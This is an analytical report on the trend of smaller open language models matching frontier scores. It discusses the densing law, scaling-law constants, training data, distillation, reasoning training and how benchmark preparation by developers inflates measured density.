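Nobody outside the companies can check the size of closed models, but the largest open models have passed GPT-4's reported size. Tunguz lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion, both from July 2026. The research firm Omdia, as quoted in BizTechReports' *Frontier AI Model Growth Slows as Small Models Scale Up* (2026), estimates that frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021. Because that is an average, sizes could have risen, fallen and risen again during the period. If frontier models are growing again, the lag before a consumer graphics card can match their scores should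 get longer, unless density or the cards' memory grows faster as well.

### How far behind are open models of any size?

A model on a consumer card trails the frontier partly because it's small and partly because it's open. Comparing its lag with that of open models of any size gives an idea of how much each factor contributes.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), or 7 ECI points, between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Llama-3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

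The subtraction suggests that the size limit adds only three or four months to the lag on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but the two lags aren't really comparable. One comes from single tests and the other from an index of many. The index analysis also counts an open model as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower, as with DeepSeek-V2's 125 points against GPT-4's 126. Three or four months would be surprisingly short, because going from Llama-3.1-405B to 28B takes 3.9 halvings of the parameter count, and each would have taken less than a month.

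Between January and late May 2026, open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. For each date, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of it. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher. It's not clear that the gap has widened since October 2025, because four months is well within the earlier interval and the method changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly.

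The true gap may be larger, according to Epoch AI, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions and closed developers don't always release their best models. The lag can also be longer on individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how long open models take to match closed ones on benchmarks with public and private questions. It covers 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private, with about 110 comparisons. For each benchmark, it measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each of a series of score thresholds, usually 5 points apart. The current lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both, the lag was shortest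 around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

Some of the difference may come from how testers run the models. To keep their questions private, several testers use outside companies to run Chinese open models, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged which comparisons were fair, and the authors overruled it in some cases. Even so, the near-doubling of the lag gives some idea of how much the benchmark tuning Epoch warns about could matter. If the same ratio applies to small models, a lag of 7 months on GPQA Diamond would become about a year on questions that developers have never seen.

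These figures describe gaps that open models have already closed. The LessWrong post calls this the backward-looking lag, meaning the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches. Unless the pace stays the same, past lags don't tell you how long today's best closed model will stay ahead.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe the months after May as a breakout period for open models and consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks people use paid closed models for. However, Kimi K3 is far too large for a consumer card.

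### Single cards in 2026

Epoch's analysis of consumer cards ends in August 2025, but later scores allow a rough update. By April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on the Intelligence Index, eight months after GPT-5's release. Tunguz's *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes* reports that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026. GLM-5.2, an open model with 753B parameters, scored 51.

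*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, from early March, was the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score. Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough for an RTX 4090 by Epoch's limit, passed that score five to six months later. This lag is slightly shorter than the 6.3 months that Epoch AI found on an older version of the index. It is only one comparison, and the best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, was well ahead with a score of 60.

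In *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. Going from 753B to 40B parameters takes 4.2 halvings, so his forecast implies a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to the densing law. Qwen3.8 27B reached that level on the Intelligence Index about two months after GLM-5.2's release, much sooner than Osman expected. That doesn't settle whether it can replace GLM-5.2 in practice. Tunguz points out that small models have memorized less and have to reason more to compensate, and longer reasoning also takes up more of the card's memory.

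### Trends on laptops

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of people's everyday use a local model could handle. It tested more than 20 models on about a million queries, roughly half of them real ChatGPT prompts and half reasoning questions. For the chat prompts, a local model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. The share of queries that local models could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025.

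"Intelligence per Watt" mainly studies accuracy per watt, so it defines a local model as one with at most 20B active parameters, which lets the total size grow. Its 2023 model, Mixtral 8x7B, has 47B parameters in total and fits on a 24-gigabyte card at 4 bits. Its strongest local model from 2025, gpt-oss-120B, has about 120B and runs on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Part of the improvement therefore comes from extra memory. But Qwen3-4B, with less than a tenth of Mixtral's total parameters, handled 49.6% of queries on average, more than twice the 2023 share.

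The size of the improvement is uncertain, however. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that the best local models improved by a relative 32% on chat and 50% on reasoning over the same period. Those gains are hard to reconcile with a threefold rise in the share of queries handled.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* instead keeps the memory constant at 128 gigabytes, the amount in the most expensive MacBook Pro from May 2024 to May 2026. For each of five dates, the post uses a leading open model that fits in that memory and generates at least five tokens per second. The scores are from version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index.

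| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70B | 70B | 10 |
| Oct 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72B | 72B | 16 |
| Mar 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 70B | 14 |
| Oct 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117B | 5.1B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B | 13B | 47 |

The post attributes the jump in 2025 mainly to mixture-of-experts models. With a dense 70B model, the laptop has to read about 40 gigabytes of weights for each token, which limits it to 8 to 12 tokens per second. With gpt-oss-120B, it reads only the weights active for each token and generates 40 to 60 tokens per second. The 2026 entry, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also needed stronger compression. It doesn't fit in the laptop's memory at full precision, but a version that stores most of its weights in about 2 bits each takes 80.8 gigabytes.

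The March 2025 entry makes the jump look more sudden than it was. The best available score can't have fallen from 16 to 14, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available. Small reasoning models were also available by then, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was released that month and would have run easily on the laptop. In the data Epoch AI collected, QwQ-32B scored 48 on an earlier version of the index, compared with 26 for Qwen2.5 32B.

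### Why a doubled score is not a doubled density

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* uses the rise in index score from 10 to 47 to calculate that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months. The post compares this with Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. But doubling the index score has no fixed meaning, unlike doubling the number of transistors.

Another year at the post's rate would take the score from 47 to 102, but the index averages test results and can't go above 100. The post predicts a score of about 75, which implies slower growth than the rate it calculated.

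The ratio between two scores also depends on which tests the index includes. In the version Epoch AI used in August 2025, GPT-5 scored 69 and Gemma 3 27B scored 25, a ratio of 2.8. In version 4.0, GPT-5 scored 42 at its medium setting and Gemma 3 scored 10, a ratio of 4.2. The models hadn't changed, but harder tests had brought the weaker model's score closer to zero. yaroslavvb notes that models from 2023 score so low on the current index that even their order is unreliable. A trend that starts near the bottom of the scale will therefore show many doublings.

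Measuring density requires converting each score into an effective size and dividing that by the model's actual size. With the invented constants from the worked example, doubling a score from 30% to 60% takes a reference model 12 times as large, while doubling it from 40% to 80% takes one 104 times as large. On the MacBook, the highest-scoring model of May 2026 stores four times as many parameters as the one from May 2024.

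The post's data do allow a comparison at similar scores. gpt-oss-120B scored 33 in August 2025, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 in April 2026. The total parameter count fell from 117B to 31B in 7.9 months, which gives a doubling time of at most 4.1 months. The same calculation with Qwen3.5 9B, which scored 32 in March 2026, gives about two months. However, both newer models have more active parameters than gpt-oss-120B, which uses only 5.1B per token.

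## Why do fewer parameters now suffice for the same score?

Xiao and colleagues credit most of the growth in density to more and better training text. Developers have also distilled small models from large ones, changed the architecture and trained models to reason at length. Nobody has measured all these causes on the same set of models. Estimates come from scaling formulas, small experiments and comparisons between released models, and they often disagree.

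### Longer training

Meta trained LLaMA-7B on 1 trillion tokens. Fourteen months later it released Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. Because the density calculation compares every model with a reference trained on 1 trillion tokens, the extra text would have raised density even if Meta had changed nothing else.

The scaling law gives an estimate of how much. The task is to find the size of the reference model that reaches the same loss with 1 trillion tokens as the 8B model does with 15 trillion:

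A / N_ref^α + B / (1 trillion)^β = A / (8 billion)^α + B / (15 trillion)^β

The constant E, which represents unavoidable loss, is the same on both sides and cancels out. For the other constants, we can use the values from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which tried to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' fit and got A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

1. The size term of the 8B model is 0.173.
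2. The data term is 0.085 with 1 trillion tokens and 0.032 with 15 trillion, so the extra text lowers the loss by 0.053.
3. The reference model has to make up that 0.053 by being larger, so its size term must be 0.120.
4. It therefore needs 8 × (0.173 / 0.120)^(1/0.3478) billion parameters, or about 23B.
5. The density of the 8B model is 23 / 8, or about 2.9.

Hoffmann and colleagues published A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these constants, the size term is almost the same (0.175), but the extra text lowers the loss by 0.095 instead of 0.053. The reference model then needs 82B parameters, and the density is 10.2.

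The table adds three more sets of constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit for C4, a public collection of web text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports a fit to 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs, made to check a piece of software. The fourth column shows the computation used to train the 8B model divided by the computation needed to train the reference model that matches it. The last column compares this ratio with the four doublings that the densing law predicts for the 14 months between the two Meta models.

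| Constants | Density of the 8B model | Matching reference | Extra computation | Share of four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 10.2 | 82B | 1.5 times | 84% |
| Hoffmann, before rounding | 6.6 | 53B | 2.3 times | 68% |
| C4 fit | 3.0 | 24B | 5.0 times | 39% |
| Besiroglu replication | 2.9 | 23B | 5.2 times | 38% |
| Fit to smaller Chinchilla runs | 1.8 | 14B | 8.4 times | 21% |

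Longer training could therefore explain most of the growth in density or only a fifth of it, which leaves a factor of between 1.6 and 9 for all the other causes together. Dividing the growth among causes requires choosing a set of constants first, and this choice can affect the result more than any measurement of the other causes.

The low values are more credible than the value of 10. Part of the difference comes from rounding, since Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded β was 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The original constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla and got the same figure from their two other methods. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' replication also imply about 20.

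The replication has weaknesses too. Besiroglu and colleagues had to read the data off a chart in the original paper, which gave them 240 usable runs out of more than 400. The standard error of B is 62% of its value, although errors in B and β partly cancel out. All the Chinchilla runs used at most 500 billion tokens, so 1 trillion and 15 trillion tokens are outside the range of the data. These formulas also predict the loss on general text, while density depends on the loss on answers to benchmark questions. Xiao and colleagues' own constants could give another result.

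*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) provides a more direct check, with models of four sizes trained on different amounts of the same web text. Its 1.7B model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 10.2 after 300 billion tokens, and its 3.8B model reached 10.3 after 50 billion. Training on six times as many tokens therefore made up for a slightly more than twofold difference in size. The formula predicts a larger difference for the same case: a model trained on 50 billion tokens would have to be 3.2 times as large to match the 1.7B model with the lowest constants in the table, 4.6 times with the replication's and 10.7 times with the published ones.

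On the average of 15 benchmarks, the longer training had a larger effect, roughly a factor of three to four. The exact figure depends on which of two random seeds is used for the larger models. Both results suggest that the published constants overstate the effect. However, Lu and Liu used the same learning rate for every model size, and better settings for some sizes could change the comparison.

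This part of density growth, whatever its exact size, comes from more training computation rather than better methods. Based on the replication's constants, Meta used about five times as much computation to train the 8B model as it would have needed for an equally good 23B reference model.

Longer training also has diminishing returns. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. With the replication's constants, training on that much text would raise the density of an 8B model only from 2.9 to 3.6, and no amount of text could raise it above 7. With the published constants, density would more than double, to about 22. So whether developers have nearly used up this source of growth also depends on which constants are right.

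The same extra text raises a large model's density much more than a small one's. With the replication's constants, training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion gives a density of 1.6 for a 1B model, 2.9 for an 8B model and 21 for a 70B model. A large model has a small size term, so the data term makes up more of the loss that better training can remove. With the published constants, the 70B model would beat a reference model of any size, so its density would be undefined.

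Capability per parameter can grow without more training computation. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same amount of training computation. It has about an eighth as many parameters. Some of that improvement comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, but this probably doesn't explain all of it, because Chinchilla also improved that balance and still needed 70B parameters and more computation than GPT-3.

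### Filtered and synthetic data

Developers used to train on fairly lightly filtered web text. They now often use trained classifiers to select useful pages, and they add synthetic text written by other models. Microsoft's Phi series is the best-known example. According to *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), the approach began in 2023 with competitive models trained on just 7 billion tokens of textbook-style data, and later Phi models extended it to billions of parameters.

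The later Phi models scored well for their size. In Epoch AI's data, the 15B Phi-4 scored 71% on MMLU-Pro in December 2024, about the same as the 70% that Qwen2.5 32B, a model twice its size, had scored three months earlier. Qwen2.5 14B had scored 63.7%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because Microsoft and Alibaba also used different architectures, amounts of text and tuning. Phi-3's poor results on trivia also show that this kind of training data can help with some tests and not others.

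The most useful controlled comparison is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han. They took one public model recipe (from GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and one public collection of text (from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb) for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the recipes on the different collections, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest training budget, the newest text reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

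The newest recipe with the newest text gave a 1.57-fold reduction a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains above would give. All of these are reductions in computation, not in size. If a developer keeps Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, a reduction in computation is split equally between the two, so the parameter count falls by the square root of that reduction. A 15-fold reduction in computation then means about 4 times fewer parameters, or one halving every three years.

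That is far slower than one halving every 3.5 months, probably partly because the experiment leaves out several other causes. Patel and Han chose the best model size for each budget, so no model gained from overtraining, and they did not study distillation, synthetic data or reasoning training. They also trained each model with at most 10^19 operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 used, and some improvements may have their full effect only in larger models.

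For data quality, however, they suspect the opposite. Useless text harms a small model more than a large one because the small model has less room for it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who wants to train for a long time has to repeat it. If they are right, the 12-fold gain overstates what better data does for large models but may be a fair guide for small ones.

Other estimates of the gain from data are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* draws on a large comparison by Li and colleagues (2024), which found most older web collections to be within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency. They claimed a tenfold gain for their own collection, DCLM. *FLUX* (2026) claims to match a DCLM-trained model's score with 34% less computation, which would allow about 1.2 times fewer parameters at Chinchilla's ratio.

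One paper, *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), also compares sizes directly, though for models that process images as well as text. Its 1B model, trained on carefully selected data, beat a model four times as large trained on the unselected data. The scores were 61.9% against 54.7% on a set of public benchmarks, but only 49.5% against 48.2% on a second set. Selection therefore cut the parameters needed for the same score by at least a factor of four on both sets, without longer training. The result may not carry over to models that only handle text.

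It's also unclear how much better data helps a heavily overtrained model. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes between data selection that raises the best score a model can reach and selection that only gets it to the same score sooner. Its analysis and experiments suggest that selection raises the best score only if the original training text differs from the target task in a way that selection can correct. Otherwise, the gain tends to shrink as training gets longer.

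If better data mostly speeds up learning, its benefit can't simply be added to that of longer training, because part of it disappears when a developer also trains for 15 trillion tokens. The lasting gains come from making the text more like the target task, which can be hard to distinguish from training on the test task. Patel and Han found that The Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText. They think this is because their tests mostly resemble ordinary English web text.

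### Architecture

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, attributes most of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the architecture that nearly all large language models still use. But GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the switch can't explain why models since then have needed fewer parameters.

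Gundlach and colleagues tested later changes to activation functions, the way the model represents word order, normalization and learning-rate schedules by removing them one at a time from a small modern Transformer. They also compared optimizers. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. As in Patel and Han's experiment, the gains overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold saving at small scale, while multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7-fold.

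At the training budgets typical of 2023, they estimate a 2.6-fold compute saving from everything except the switch to Transformers and the move to Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters. If the ratio is held fixed, this saving would reduce the parameter count by a factor of 1.6, and Patel and Han's 3.7-fold saving from newer recipes would reduce it by a factor of 1.9. Both estimates suggest that such changes have less than doubled capability per parameter since 2019.

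They may have made a larger indirect contribution. Patel and Han argue that newer recipes are valuable mainly because they keep very large and long training runs stable, which a comparison of small models can't show. Without that stability, developers might not have been able to train small models on 15 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues' Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so their results also provide little evidence about problems that appear only in larger models.

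The mixture-of-experts design usually contributes to density growth only if one counts active parameters. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that this design halves the computation needed for training.

### Distillation from larger models

Four of the five compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined were less dense than the larger models they came from. This comparison doesn't show whether distillation produces a better small model than ordinary training, which is what developers usually want to know.

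Lu and Liu tested this directly by training a 1.7B-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The students learned from the text and also learned to match the probabilities their teacher gave to every possible next token. The teachers had 0.7B to 8B parameters and had been trained on 10 billion to 300 billion tokens.

Distillation raised the best student's average benchmark score by about 1.7 points, a relative gain of 4.3%. Without a teacher, the 1.7B model averaged 40.1% and the 3.8B model 42.2%, so distillation helped roughly as much as increasing the size from 1.7B to 3.3B. By the same calculation, it helped less with predicting text, where the best teacher matched the effect of about 1.5 times as many parameters on unfamiliar kinds of text and 1.2 times as many on text like the training data. The benchmark estimate is the least certain, because two 3.8B models that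 differed only in their random seed scored 0.7 points apart.

A stronger teacher didn't always help the student more. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B model improved the student's benchmark scores by 4.3%, the 3.8B by 3.5% and the 8B by 2.8%. Even a 0.7B teacher with less training than the student helped a little.

The best teacher in this experiment was the same size as the student but scored 43.2% on the benchmarks, while the student scored about 41.8%. The student was therefore denser than a model trained without a teacher but less dense than its teacher, as one would expect from Xiao and colleagues' results. Training the teacher took six times as much computation as training the student normally would, and training the student directly with that much computation would have produced a better model. Distillation makes more sense when the teacher already exists or can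 teach many students.

Results from released models are harder to interpret because developers rarely publish a version trained without a teacher. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a distilled model, scored 67% on MMLU-Pro in Epoch AI's data. Gemma 2 27B, which Google had used as a teacher for smaller models, scored 57%. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose from 36% to 43%. Google also had almost nine months between the two releases to improve other parts of its training.

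The Qwen models suggest that distillation narrows the gap between smaller and larger models. Qwen2.5 14B scored 6.3 points lower on MMLU-Pro than Qwen2.5 32B. In the next generation, Alibaba distilled the 14B model from larger ones but gave the 32B model the full post-training procedure. With reasoning turned on, the 14B model scored 77% and the 32B model 79.8%, a gap of 2.8 points. The smaller model was a point ahead on the Intelligence Index but almost 7 points behind on GPQA Diamond. Scores nearer the top of a test tend to bunch together, so distillation may not explain the whole change.

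DeepSeek used a simpler form of distillation in January 2025. It trained existing Qwen models on text that its much larger R1 had written, including R1's reasoning. The 32B version scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 47% and 70% for Qwen2.5 32B. The 14B version also scored 74% on MMLU-Pro, more than 10 points above Qwen2.5 14B. Since these models also learned to reason at length, their gains don't measure distillation alone.

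Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, shows that the benefit can be uneven. According to aicentral.blog, Meta trained this 30B model to match the output probabilities of its closed Muse Spark 1.2, then trained it further on tasks that require tools. In Meta's own tests, it scored 75.5 on MCP Atlas, a benchmark for using tools over several steps, while Qwen3.6-27B scored 62.5 and Gemma 4 31B scored 54.2. It scored lower than the Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark (76.0 against 77.2), and much lower on OSWorld, which tests computer use (65.9 against 75.6).

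Artificial Analysis also measured an 82% hallucination rate for Muse Glimmer on its test of factual knowledge, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6-27B. Muse Glimmer often answered confidently when it lacked the facts. Its scores therefore don't show a general increase in capability per parameter. Meta hasn't disclosed the size of the teacher model, Muse Spark, so nobody outside the company can check whether Muse Glimmer has more capability per parameter than its teacher.

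### Training to reason at length

Reasoning training can raise a model's scores without adding parameters. The table compares models of the same size with and without it, using scores that Epoch AI collected. The first two score columns are percentages.

| Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (Sept 2024) | QwQ-32B (Mar 2025) | 47 → 59 | 70 → 76 | 26 → 48 |
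| Phi-4, 15B (Dec 2024) | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus (Apr 2025) | 57.5 → 68.9 | 71 → 76 | – |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B (Mar 2025) | Magistral Small (June 2025) | 45 → 64 | 66 → 75 | 26 → 36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24B (June 2025) | Magistral Small (June 2025) | 51 → 64 | 68 → 75 | 32 → 36 |

Reasoning training added 11 to 19 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 to 9 on MMLU-Pro. QwQ-32B scored 6 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B on MMLU-Pro, about as much as Alibaba gained by going from 14B to 32B parameters in the Qwen2.5 series. On that test, reasoning training therefore helped about as much as doubling the model's size. It probably helped more than that on GPQA Diamond, where QwQ-32B also passed the 51.5% that Llama-3.1-405B scores without long reasoning.

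The first three pairs may overstate the effect, because the models in each pair came out several months apart and developers were also improving their other training methods during that time. For example, Magistral Small scored 19 points higher than Mistral Small 3.1 on GPQA Diamond and 10 points higher on the Intelligence Index, but only 13 and 4 points higher than Mistral Small 3.2, which came out ten days after Magistral Small.

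The gains also depend on how well the developer carries out the training. Alibaba's early version of QwQ-32B, released in November 2024 as QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 9 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B on GPQA Diamond but 5 points lower on MMLU-Pro. By March 2025, the finished QwQ-32B scored higher than Qwen2.5 32B on both.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that moving to reasoning models helps about as much as ten times more pre-training computation. At Chinchilla's ratio, that corresponds to a model with about three times as many parameters, though reasoning models also have to generate many more tokens.

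This contributes to the lags that Epoch AI measured for consumer graphics cards and to the recent comparisons on the Intelligence Index, but not directly to the published densing-law rate, which covers only base models. The causes of progress per parameter therefore differ between these measures, even where the doubling times look similar.

The effects of reasoning training and distillation are also hard to separate. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model and Alibaba's QwQ-32B both started from Qwen2.5 32B. The distilled model scored 3 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA Diamond, but 2 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 7 lower on the Intelligence Index. Copying a larger model's reasoning thus gave a large part of the gain that Alibaba got from its own reasoning training. Adding the full gain from distillation to the full gain from reasoning training would count much of the same improvement twice.

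## How much of the growth is preparation for the tests?

Developers know which benchmarks people will judge their models by, and the text they select or write for training often resembles those benchmarks. Some of the measured growth in density could therefore come from preparation that raises scores more than it improves the models at other work. This can happen in three ways:

- **Contamination** means that the training data contains the benchmark's own questions or answers. A model that has memorized them gets a score, and therefore an effective size, that it couldn't get on new questions.
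- **Training on the test task** means that the training data contains other material of the same kind and format, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions. The model gets better at taking that kind of test, so its effective size rises even if it knows no more about the subject.
- **Benchmark selection** means that developers or researchers report the tests and set-ups on which a model does well. The model stays the same, but the density calculation uses its most flattering results.

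If preparation multiplied every model's effective size by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. But the reference curve is much flatter at high scores, so the same gain in points multiplies effective size by more for a better model, and even a constant habit can speed up the measured growth. Suppose developers always try four test set-ups and report the best result, and that scores vary between set-ups with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best result will then be about 2 points above the average. With the invented constants from the worked example, those 2 points multiply effective size by 1.2 for a model that scores 65% and by 2.4 for one that scores 80%. As the best models go from 65% to 80%, the habit therefore adds almost a full doubling to the measured growth in effective size.

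Xiao and colleagues use the same five benchmarks for every model, so a developer can't raise a model's density by leaving out a bad result. But they chose widely used benchmarks, which developers have most reason to prepare for, and they prefer the scores in developers' own reports. Those scores can also depend on the testing software. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that one popular program marked only about 70% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions as correct.

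### Newer and older models at equal training computation

The best evidence on training on the test task comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt's *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, including Pythia, LLaMA, Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and several generations of Qwen, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as mixing instruction data into pre-training, or choosing training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

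To compare the two groups at equal training computation, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new + r

C is the pre-training compute (6ND), r is the score from guessing, and c is the point on the log scale at which models begin to do better than guessing. "New" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models over older ones that used the same compute. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

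They then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was only half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, some of them from chance level to well above it, while the newer ones had gained little, as one would expect if the newer models had already seen a lot of similar material.

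Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals then removed the difference.

Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, but so did dividing the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English, and this gap also disappeared after the shared fine-tuning. The gap between older and newer models may therefore partly reflect differences between developers.

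A small advantage could also have gone undetected. In a second analysis of the same models, the standard errors were 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K, so the newer models could have a real lead of about 1 point on MMLU or 6 on GSM8K.

The GSM8K result is also harder to interpret, because working through 600,000 maths examples teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. An older model that catches up this way may have learned the same useful skill that newer models learned in pre-training. The MMLU result is easier to interpret, because questions from other benchmarks are unlikely to teach much of the law or medicine that MMLU covers.

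### The same questions in another format

ARC Challenge and HellaSwag also have four possible answers per question, but testers normally use a cloze format for them. They give the model only the question, calculate the probability it assigns to each answer as a continuation, and count the most probable answer as its choice. In MMLU, the prompt instead lists all four options, and the model picks one.

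In the cloze format, newer models had no significant lead on ARC Challenge or HellaSwag at equal computation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the multiple-choice practice questions reduced the differences to 1.4 and 0.9 points. Switching MMLU to the cloze format also reduced the newer models' lead on that test, from 6.8 points to 0.8.

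Contamination can't easily explain this, because a model that had learned the content of leaked ARC Challenge questions should have done better in both formats. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily know more.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five harder tests, using the same practice material. One of them, MuSR, consists of multi-step reasoning problems. The table gives the newer models' lead in points at equal computation and the size of the difference after the shared fine-tuning.

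| Test | Newer models' lead | Difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The remaining differences on MMLU-Pro and MATH are statistically significant, possibly because the practice material suited those tests less well. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. With six wrong options removed from each MMLU-Pro question, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to a statistically insignificant 1.6.

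The table covers three of the densing law's five benchmarks; the study did not include the two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The newer models' lead disappears on MMLU, falls by 40% on BBH and mostly remains on the hardest level of MATH. Alibaba's base models also came closest to the published doubling time on MATH, so it isn't obvious that this kind of preparation contributed most where growth was fastest. But the practice examples contained much less of the mathematical notation that MATH uses, so better-matched material might have removed more of the lead.

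### From equal computation to equal size

These results are consistent with continued growth in capability per parameter. Density compares models with the same number of parameters, and newer models of a given size usually train on far more text, which takes more computation.

Suppose that, after the shared fine-tuning, a model's score depended only on its training computation. A reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would then need N × D / 1 trillion parameters to match a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, so density would be proportional to the number of training tokens. That number rose 15-fold in the 14 months from LLaMA-7B to Llama 3 8B, so density would have doubled every 3.6 months. The densing law could therefore hold almost exactly even if newer models scored no better than older ones trained with the same computation.

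Extra text can't replace parameters that easily, so it is interesting that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which had used about the same computation. The parameter count fell almost ninefold in nine months, which means capability per parameter doubled every 2.9 months. They don't specify whether they compared scores before or after fine-tuning. But the formula explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after fine-tuning, with almost no effect of date, so two models with similar computation should also have had similar scores at that stage.

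The scaling law predicts that Llama 3 8B should have done worse than Llama 2 70B. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 26B parameters to reach the loss predicted for Llama 2 70B. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, it would need about 13B. If the two models were equal, something other than longer training or practice on the test task made up for a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 in size. Better training text is the most likely explanation. The factor is rough because it comes from only one pair of models and the formula predicts loss on general text.

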